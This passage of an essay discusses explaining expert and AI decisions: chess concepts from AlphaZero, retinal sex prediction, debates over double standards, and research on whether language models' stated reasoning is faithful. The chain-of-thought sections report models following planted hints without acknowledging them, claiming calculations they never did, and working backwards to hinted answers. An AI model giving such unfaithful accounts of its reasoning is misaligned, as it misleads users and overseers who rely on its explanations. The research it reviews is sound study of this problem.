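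The grandmasters learned the concepts much as the dermatologist's student learns, by seeing cases and the right answers, without being given a name or description for any concept. The researchers tried to describe some of the concepts, but their descriptions were vague. They summarised one roughly as manoeuvres that range across the whole board, which no player could use to find a move. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word, because a description in existing words will always make it sound like something familiar.

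Most of AlphaZero's play remains unexplained. The method can find only concepts that can be written as a weighted sum, and it looks for one concept behind each plan when there may be several. The filtering percentages measure how many candidate concepts were discarded. The study doesn't report what share of AlphaZero's moves the remaining concepts explain. Even after their lesson, the grandmasters missed 27 of the 51 test puzzles.

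### Seeing a patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

Researchers have had more success putting into words what models have learned about the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported a model that could tell from a photograph of the retina whether the patient was male or female. Eye specialists had not known of any visible difference. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, which means that, given one photograph from a male patient and one from a female patient, it would tell which was which 97 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result, but another model has since reached 0.93.

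Poplin's team also made heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answer. The maps usually highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Specialists could see from them which areas mattered to the model, but not which features of those areas it used. Biederman and Shiffrar would have been in much the same position if Carlson had circled the bead on the chicks and they had never noticed its shape.

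*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) went further by treating such pictures only as a source of guesses. The researchers trained their own model, studied visualisations of how it reached its answers, and wrote down 14 specific ways in which men's and women's eyes might differ. Nine of the guesses held up on 100 photographs not used in training. Because a few of 14 guesses are likely to look right by luck, the researchers tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up again. In men's eyes, the network of blood vessels is longer, has more branches and more branching points, and covers more of the upper quarter on the side nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc is also darker.

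The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts. Beforehand, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance and no better than the non-experts. After a brief lesson, the ophthalmologists improved by 2.63 standard deviations. People who are all guessing get similar scores, so a moderate gain can amount to many standard deviations. According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), both groups went from about 50 per cent correct to about 66. Because both groups had the lesson, we can't tell how much practice alone would have helped. Still, the ophthalmologists had looked at retinas for years without picking up the difference, though nobody had asked them to look for it.

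Much of what the models use to predict sex remains unidentified. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier attempt to predict sex from features that eye doctors already knew how to measure, such as the angles of the vessels and the shape of the optic disc. Together, these features reached an AUC of about 0.78. That attempt used different eyes from the model studies, so the gap between 0.78 and the models' 0.97 is only a rough guide to how much the named features miss. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still called the features behind the models' predictions elusive.

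The tests on new photographs compared men's eyes with women's, so they provided evidence about how the eyes differ, but not about whether the model relies on any of the five differences, such as the length of the vessels. To test one of them, someone could darken the area around the optic disc in a photograph of a woman's eye, change nothing else, and see whether the model's answer moves towards "male". Delavari and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the earlier work with known features, and acknowledge that they used the visualisations for inspiration. Their lesson succeeded as teaching, but its explanation of what causes the model's answers is a set of good guesses.

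### Could some skills be impossible to state?

Cheng argues that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that human-readable rules cannot fully capture. He offers a proof by contradiction. If someone could fully explain a language model, there would be a set of readable rules describing what it does with every possible input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as "if this, then that". But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so such a set of rules cannot exist.

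The proof doesn't work. The expert systems that engineers built were weak, which is unsurprising given how much the surgeons left out of their lessons, but that doesn't mean every possible set of rules is weak. A set that reproduced all of a language model's outputs would, by definition, be as capable as the model.

Cheng's other argument would fill this gap if it succeeded. He uses an old Chinese story about Cook Ding, a master at carving oxen. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the wear on the blade and the force of the cut, which all affect one another. Cheng thinks that separate rules cannot capture quantities that vary continuously and together, so a longer manual would never help. But Polanyi's formula for cycling relates two such quantities, speed and steering, in one line. And a language model runs on a digital computer, so a finite list of discrete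 instructions already reproduces everything it does. People lack a list that is short enough to read and uses terms they understand. Whether they can have one seems to be a matter of degree. Cheng himself cites a more modest theorem, that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong about some inputs. This still allows many partial explanations, and he agrees that those are worth having.

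Neither teaching study involved a language model, but Cheng extends his thesis to any system that learns complex skills in this way. The retinal study counts against the thesis, because specialists who could not tell a person's sex from an eye gained part of that ability from a short lesson on features that anyone can name. The chess study fits his thesis better. Cheng compares training a model to an apprenticeship in which the master says only "wrong" or "yes, that's it". The grandmasters learned in a similar way, and nobody has yet turned what they gained into a rule.

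In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) suggest a distinction between two kinds of tacit knowledge that may help here. The first can be put into words once someone asks the right question. The second stops working under the conditions needed to state it, as when a pianist loses her place because she is watching her fingers. They derive this distinction from the design of a computer memory that some of them sell, so it is at most suggestive about brains and neural networks. The five retinal differences seem to be of the first kind, while the chess concepts could be of either.

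Even if researchers could explain most models, doing so may not be worth the trouble. Few people can follow the evidence for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists detected by sifting an immense amount of data. Lay people who ask how the data show that it exists get a reassuring summary, because the real answer takes years of study. They accept this because some specialists understand the evidence and can train others. A loan decision that combines thousands of small facts might be just as complicated, and there may be no specialists who understand it. Hardly anyone would spend years learning to do by hand what a model does to set the price of bottled water.

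The teaching studies partly support this. Schut and colleagues had to search through AlphaZero, filter out nearly everything they found and take up much of four champions' time, and the champions solved only eleven more puzzles afterward. But the retinal study suggests that most of the work may fall on whoever first puts the knowledge into words. Delavari and colleagues needed three separate collections of photographs, but could then teach ophthalmologists in a brief lesson. The task itself has little practical use, since doctors can find a patient's sex in the file. The team chose it because nearly every medical data set records sex, and they hope to find signs of disease by the same method.

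Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Fable AI model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra. Anyone with the training can verify it by a brief calculation, but presented that way, it looked to the mathematician Terence Tao like a "massive miracle". He wrote his own account of the construction as an exercise. Such an account can help other mathematicians understand the counterexample, but it doesn't explain how the model came up with it.

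## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer, as the patient asks the dermatologist, but can't ask the bank's loan model, which only returns a number. The language model will almost always reply with a fluent explanation. Whether that explanation could be connected to the answer depends first on when the model wrote it.

A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time and computes each from all the text before it. If it writes out its reasoning and then answers, the answer can depend on the reasoning. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones before answering. If the model answers first and explains only when the user asks why, the explanation can't have influenced the answer.

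A chain of thought can influence a model's answer, but it doesn't have to. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the chains of Anthropic's Claude models or inserted mistakes into them. The answers depended on the chains much more in some tasks than in others. If a model gives the same answer after its chain has been cut short or altered, the written steps probably weren't producing it.

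Training on human text makes explanations plausible whether or not they are faithful. That text is full of people explaining themselves, in worked sums, medical notes and apologies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the words that people wrote. When a user asks how it got an answer, the likely words are the ones a person would write after getting the same answer. This training never compares an explanation with the computation it is supposed to describe. The explanation will be faithful if the model happens to work the way people say they do. (Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain themselves in a similar way, by naming a plausible cause.)

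### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its internal workings. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and traced which patterns of activity inside the model led to which others. They found two parallel paths, one that roughly estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. If the estimate is somewhere in the nineties and the last digit is 5, because 6 and 9 make 15, the sum must be 95.

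When someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. This explanation justifies the answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm it, and it would also do for teaching a child. But it is not how Claude computed the answer. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had no such guidance for doing sums without written steps and so developed its own method.

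A surgeon may likewise describe the textbook procedure when she actually does something slightly different. But she probably followed the textbook as a student, so her account at least describes how she used to work, whereas the model's account seems to describe how other people work.

One sum is weak evidence about explanations in general. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. The same researchers found a case in which Claude's written reasoning matched its computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's internal activity included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers could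 find no trace of it. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to the hinted figure.

### The hint test

Tracing a model's internals can take a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers can test the faithfulness of a model's explanations on a much larger scale by planting a hint in the prompt.

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The experimenters then give it the same question with an extra sentence, which says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. They have picked C at random from the wrong answers. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the professor's supposed opinion changed its answer, and they check whether the reasoning acknowledges this. If the model argues for C at length and never mentions the professor, its account is unfaithful. The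 result of the test is a proportion:

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all answers that the hint changed)

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. According to Young, they attributed an answer to an authority, or gave the model worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These cues systematically shifted the models' answers but never appeared in the chains of thought. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models followed a hint in the question but wrote that they saw none.

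Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

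Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, the newest from early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's, although they look much better. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, whose rate was 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young thinks the difference probably comes from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

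The measured faithfulness rate depends heavily on that standard. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also tried a procedure that accepted any chain containing a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and referred the remaining chains to a panel of three other models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the main judge gave a faithfulness rate of 68.3 per cent and the other procedure gave 98.9 per cent. A model can easily mention the professor in its chain without stating that his opinion determined its answer.

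Comparisons within one study are safer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a comparable DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. It also found some evidence that reward models make responses less faithful. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, often by predicting which ones people would prefer.

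Models also acknowledge some kinds of hint more often than others. In Young's study, they acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent of those citing a professor, and only 35.5 per cent of those presenting the answer as one the model had chosen in an earlier conversation. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A model that mentions a startling influence in its reasoning may therefore still leave out an ordinary one, such as deference to an expert.

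These rates are for the chain of thought, but a lay user may read only the final answer. Young looked for telltale words in both and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains and none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. The hint could also be missing because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

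*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a chain might set out the steps that really led to C but omit what prompted them, which would make it incomplete rather than false. But someone deciding whether to accept C needs to know about the professor, just as the loan applicant needs to know about his postcode. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed for unrelated reasons. That would make the models look less faithful than they are.

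Planted hints are also artificial, but the problem occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models given naturally worded questions sometimes showed systematic biases that their reasoning never mentioned, or took clearly illogical shortcuts. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others but had the same faults. Developers no longer treat written reasoning as a sufficient check on what a model is doing.

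### Can models report anything accurately?

The hint test measures whether a model mentions an influence without being asked, but a model that doesn't mention it might still report it correctly when asked. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

They invented decisions for 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two flats that differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each respect, the researchers drew a random weight *w* between −100 and +100, and Macbeth took the flat with the higher total

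*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* measures how much of that feature a flat has. He was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The researchers trained two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.

They then gave the models new choices and worked out which weights they were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to play each character and report how heavily they were weighing each feature. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without this training, the models' answers to the same questions gave correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people want in a flat can't explain the result.

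Next, the researchers trained the models to report correctly by showing them the right weights for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result that Plunkett and colleagues found for people, about 0.80. The models' reports still left over 40 per cent of the variation in the weights unaccounted for. The models improved after getting feedback on their explanations, which the dermatologist did not get.

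The training also improved reports about characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, with GPT-4o's correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. This evidence is weaker because a model that hasn't been trained on Jean Valjean's preferences probably uses common sense to choose a cereal for him, and common sense might also produce the right report.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models find the weights by introspection. Training a model to choose as Macbeth does may also have taught it to describe Macbeth correctly, even if the description doesn't draw on the process that makes the choices. The researchers also tested only choices between options with a few measurable features, which are much simpler than most things people ask language models to do.

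### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested more directly whether a model's reports depend on its internal state. He recorded a model's activations while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. The difference is a list of numbers *v* that roughly represents "all caps". He told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. To inject the thought, he changed the activations *z* to *z* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the injection. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed to relate to loudness or shouting.

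Lindsey counts a model's report of its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate, would have changed had the state been different, and was not inferred from the model's own earlier words. If an injection makes a model write about bridges for three paragraphs, for example, the model can tell from the text that something is unusual. In the successful trials, the model reported an injection before it had written anything that revealed the concept. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the fact that it has the thought, not just produce the word, but he had only indirect evidence of this.

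With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. The models usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones produced nonsense. After researchers injected "dust", one reply described a tiny speck, as if there were dust in front of the model. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did better than the older Claude models, so the ability may grow, but Lindsey stresses that models still fail most of the time. Even in a successful report, the model may make up extra details, such as that the thought felt intense.

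Other researchers have since studied the same effect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open-source models could often tell that something was unusual but couldn't identify it, and then tended to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple".

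Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes how researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply to a question about a crooked painting. When they asked whether it had meant to write this, the model typically apologised and called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own and said it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting. The model's judgement about whether it had meant the word depended on its earlier activations, which suggests a kind of introspection, but it invented the reason.

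### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues investigated which of a model's internal representations it can report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They calculated these patterns from the derivative ∂*h*_final/∂*h*_ℓ, averaged over a thousand texts. This derivative measures how much the activations at the end of the network change when those in an earlier layer ℓ change slightly. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model could put into words if the occasion arose.

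Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" inside the model was strong. When they replaced this with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test with other categories, such as countries and animals, the same kind of swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

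The model's reports draw on a small part of what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full representations of concepts into a part made up of reportable patterns, which typically accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. When they swapped the reportable part of one item for that of another, the new item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped the rest, scaled to the same strength, it appeared there in 5 per cent.

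The remaining activity matters for other tasks. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the reportable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. This looks a lot like tacit knowledge, because the model's skill at writing Spanish did not depend on the information it used to name the language.

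What a model can report also depends on the question. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a story, it used the right tense, but the word "past" did not appear among its reportable patterns. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place. The surgeons also recalled steps once an analyst asked about them. But a concept that a question brings up may not have had the same form or role when the model did the task.

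The researchers call their method approximate. Its basic form covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and many important concepts need several items. Naming the sport a model has just selected is also much easier than explaining why it gave a patient one diagnosis and not another.

### Checking the answer

People and models both reconstruct some of their reasons after the fact. But when the dermatologist says she went by the sharp edge of the rash, nobody can replace the concept of "sharp edge" in her brain and see whether her diagnosis changes. Researchers can make this kind of change in a model, and they can repeat it with many concepts and questions to find out how often the model's reports are right.

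A lay user can't do this, because it takes access to the model's activations, which a company may not give outsiders, and the expertise to interpret them. But anyone who can question the model can run a crude version of the hint test by asking again in a new conversation without the professor's opinion. If the answer changes, the opinion may well have mattered, whatever explanation the model gave. The answer might vary anyway, and repeating both versions a few times helps check for this.

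## Should machines have to explain more than people do?

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. The committee was willing to delay the use of neural networks that could not yet do this. The dermatologist could not fully explain her decisions either, but nobody proposes that she stop seeing patients.

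Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that such demands hold machines to an unrealistic standard. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The reasons people give for their decisions do not reveal the processes that produced the decisions.
2. We accept those reasons anyway, even from judges and officials.
3. Opaque machines can provide reasons that are about as good.
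4. So it is a double standard to demand a view of a machine's inner workings as well, unless some relevant difference between machines and people justifies it.

They cite psychological evidence like that described earlier and also give examples from the courts. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then look for a precedent to support it. When she says how much weight she gave each factor in sentencing, she doesn't reveal how her brain arrived at those weights.

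Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and dispute only what form it should take. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, and by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, her friends need no further explanation, and a description of her neurons would only confuse them. Likewise, a driver who doesn't qualify for the cheapest insurance should be told that he would have qualified if he had driven less at night, but he doesn't need the model's parameters.

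They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who decides. A program that ranks web pages may need only a certificate, whereas parole decisions by either a judge or a program need regular checks on their results. They answer the objection that one program can judge millions of people by noting that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country.

They do allow that it could be right to demand more of machines where machines can do much better than people. In 2019 they didn't think transparency was such a case, because they knew of nobody who had argued that machines have the greater potential for it. But machines clearly do in one respect, since the bank's engineers can rerun an application with a different postcode, which they can't do with a loan officer. The test takes little work and doesn't require anyone to understand the model's parameters. It therefore seems reasonable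 to require the bank to answer some questions about its model that it could not answer about its staff.

### Living up to one's reasons

The philosopher Uwe Peters, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), replies that people who state a reason also commit themselves to it. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because she dislikes his accent, but says he lacked experience. If she then hires somebody else with no experience, her colleagues may accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she may start to give experience real weight. Her explanation then fits her later decisions better than it fitted the original one.

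Peters finds some support for this in follow-ups to the experiments with swapped photographs. People who had explained a choice they never made tended to pick the same face when they chose again. In another study, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had answered a political question. Many adopted the view the researchers had attributed to them and still held it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

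A separate program that explains a model has no such influence on the model. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the program that explains it gives age as the reason, because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a person who had said "age" might start basing their decisions on age. Peters concludes that people are sometimes more transparent than machines.

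This commitment does not help an applicant who has just received a false explanation, since it can make the explanation true only of later applicants. It also depends on somebody comparing the recruiter's decisions. Peters notes that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, and takes this as a sign that they mostly act on the reasons they give. But a rejected applicant sees only his own letter, so he may never be able to complain. Peters seems right to expect the effect to be strongest where colleagues check each other's decisions, as in medicine and the courts.

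The commitment can also come from someone other than the person or machine that made the decision. A bank that tells an applicant his debts were too high can check whether its model treats other people with similar debts the same way, and can replace the model if it doesn't. A language model's explanation becomes part of the text it uses to compute later answers in the same conversation and may influence them, but a new conversation starts without it.

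Peters also argues that habits an expert can't explain can come from rules that had good reasons behind them. A dermatologist may have begun with rules that her teachers could defend, practised them until they became automatic, and then forgotten them. Her snap judgement would still rest on good reasons in a way that a trained model's output does not. This describes doctors better than it describes chicken sexers, who learned mainly by practice.

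### Unfamiliar mistakes

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that machines can be as transparent as people, but he denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency from them. People's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, so we know roughly what to expect from them. Models learn from very different data, have different goals and change quickly. In an extreme example that Hill takes from writers who fear AI could destroy humanity, a machine might decide to turn the universe into paper clips to fulfil its instructions, which no human official would do, and might offer plausible reasons. Hill also has a more ordinary worry, that a program may discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for.

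Hill's point also holds for less extreme dangers, as the image model that recognised horses by a watermark shows. A person who could recognise horses would be very unlikely to make that mistake, so people had little reason to check for it.

Hill calls human opacity "stable, uniform, and safe". "Safe" is too strong, given how much harm human prejudice has done, but we have long experience of that prejudice and have developed some protections against it. Hill's argument would also weaken if people used one kind of model long enough to learn how it goes wrong, as Hill more or less accepts.

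His argument is a reason to find out what a model might do, which is different from giving each applicant a fuller explanation. As Hill points out, a plausible post hoc explanation could even hide the danger. Testing the model on unusual cases, or having specialists inspect it, would be more useful.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for machines in some situations. When a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, people need to know about its design to understand why. If a self-driving car swerves into a barrier, it doesn't help to hear that the car was "trying to avoid an obstacle" that wasn't there. But we treat people similarly when their bodies fail. If a driver has a stroke at the wheel, investigators ask what happened in his brain, not what his reasons were. The standard may therefore be the same for both, although we will need this kind of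 explanation more often for machines.

People also have a right to privacy, a difference that Günther and Kasirzadeh mention but don't develop. Even if a brain scan could show why a loan officer refused someone, the bank would need a very good reason to require one. A model has no privacy to invade, though its owner may have trade secrets.

### Being told and being considered

Even if the bank gave the applicant a complete and faithful account of how its model scored him, he might still complain that nobody had considered his case. Perhaps he missed several payments in the year his wife was ill, and the model had no input for her illness. On this view, people who make important decisions about others owe them due consideration, which means looking for relevant facts, listening to objections and being prepared to change their minds. Explaining the decision afterwards does not make up for failing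 to do this.

Solove and Matsumi (2024, *Fordham Law Review*) argue that machines currently cannot bring emotion, morality or value judgements to decisions about people's welfare, and that automation draws attention away from whatever is hard to quantify. A language model can at least read an applicant's letter about his wife and change its recommendation, though it is harder to say whether that counts as considering him.

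A duty of consideration need not involve a double standard, because it applies to the loan officer too. She breaches it if she refuses everyone below a cutoff without reading their letters. If a machine can't fulfil the duty, a better explanation won't solve the problem. Somebody with the authority to change the decision would have to look at the case.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A refused loan needs one because it can do serious harm and may rest on something unacceptable, such as skin colour. Many other uses of AI carry little risk and need no explanation. So far he agrees with Zerilli and colleagues, but he concludes that decisions which need an explanation should not be made by machine learning at all. He argues that an explanation helps us check a decision only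 if we already know which considerations are acceptable. If we know that, programmers can write those considerations into an ordinary program, and machine learning is unnecessary.

Robbins's argument is more convincing against opaque models than against machine learning in general. A bank may know that it can acceptably consider debts and income without knowing how much weight to give each. It could learn the weights from past loans and still have a weighted sum that a person can read.

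### Do people understand human deciders any better?

People may demand more explanation from machines partly because they think they already understand how other people decide. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested this in *The Human Black-Box* (2022) with three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. Some participants read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist looking for arthritis in scans, while others read about an algorithm doing the same job.

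Half of the participants immediately rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The rest first explained the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they could not, and then gave their rating. Psychologists often use this method to expose false confidence, because people tend to think they understand how a device works until they have to explain it.

| Who assessed the case | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
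|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm, same task | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm, same task | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm, same task | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who had to explain a human's decisions rated their understanding of them about two points lower than people who didn't. For algorithms, the difference was about one point or less. Among those who had to explain, the judge and the radiologist had little advantage left over the algorithm, but the recruiter still led by 0.8 points. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood, so they can't show that people actually understood humans and algorithms equally badly.

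Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would decide and assume that an expert does much the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging who will reoffend, and told others that they are very bad at it. Those told that people are good at it rated their understanding of a judge's decisions at 4.64, against 3.76 for the others. Ratings for an algorithm hardly differed (3.96 and 3.99). In another experiment, asking people to list ways in which they differed from a radiologist lowered their rated understanding of the radiologist's decisions from 4.17 to 3.25, but did not lower the rating for an algorithm. In experiments with 2,699 participants, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge also found that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*).

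This illusion weakens one motive for treating machines more strictly, but it doesn't show that people are content with opaque human decisions. *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* reports that participants were asked, among other things, whether a decider should have to explain exactly what information it used and how it weighed it. On a scale of 1 to 7, they demanded more transparency from algorithms than from people, by 5.79 to 5.17 for sentencing, 5.66 to 4.73 for recruiting and 5.77 to 5.43 for medical scans. But the figures for people are also well above the midpoint of 4. So the claim that "we accept" people's reasons describes what institutions do better than what these participants wanted. Demanding more explanation from judges and recruiters would be one way to end the double standard.

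The illusion also accounts for only part of people's distrust of algorithms. When participants imagined that they had failed a job screening, they rated their trust in the decision at 4.05 out of 7 if a recruiter had made it and 2.88 if an algorithm had. Differences in felt understanding statistically accounted for less than half of that gap.

A right to an explanation can create false confidence. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they did not read it. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

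### Trusting a track record

We might not need an explanation from a person or machine with a good enough record. The science writer Emma Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, suggests that people trust judges because a successful career implies sound judgement, and that a record of good decisions would reassure them about an algorithm too. She adds that someone must first show that the algorithm is more accurate in the setting where it will be used.

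The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism remains uncertain. Medical theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong, so London prefers careful tests of a model's accuracy to a requirement that it be explainable.

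The comparison with medicines is a good one, except that an aspirin tablet contains the same chemical as the tablets in the trials, while a developer may update a model after it is tested. A hospital may also use the model on patients unlike those it was tested on. Test results can also be misleading from the start, as the horse model's were. Knowing at least roughly what a model relies on helps people judge how far a good record will carry over to new cases. Even an excellent record doesn't show whether the model was wrong about the loan applicant.

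The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, known for studying how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly, asked when experience is a good reason to trust someone's judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right, and that two conditions matter instead. Her environment must be regular enough that cues she can notice reliably go with certain outcomes, and she must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those regularities.

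Kahneman and Klein gave an example of misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself and his predictions kept coming true. They also cited a review by James Shanteau in which experts such as livestock judges and test pilots performed well, while court judges and personnel selectors performed poorly. Bonezzi's participants had felt they understood judges and recruiters especially well.

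Neither condition requires experts to explain themselves. Chicken sexers meet both, and so does a dermatologist who regularly sees biopsy results. A parole board is worse off, because it can find out whether the prisoners it releases reoffend but not whether those it keeps in prison would have done so. The bank has the same problem, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model trained on the bank's records lacks those outcomes too. Kahneman and Klein thought that algorithms could outperform people where the cues are weak, because they apply the cues consistently, but consistency can't show whether the people the bank refused would have repaid.

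### What stands behind an expert

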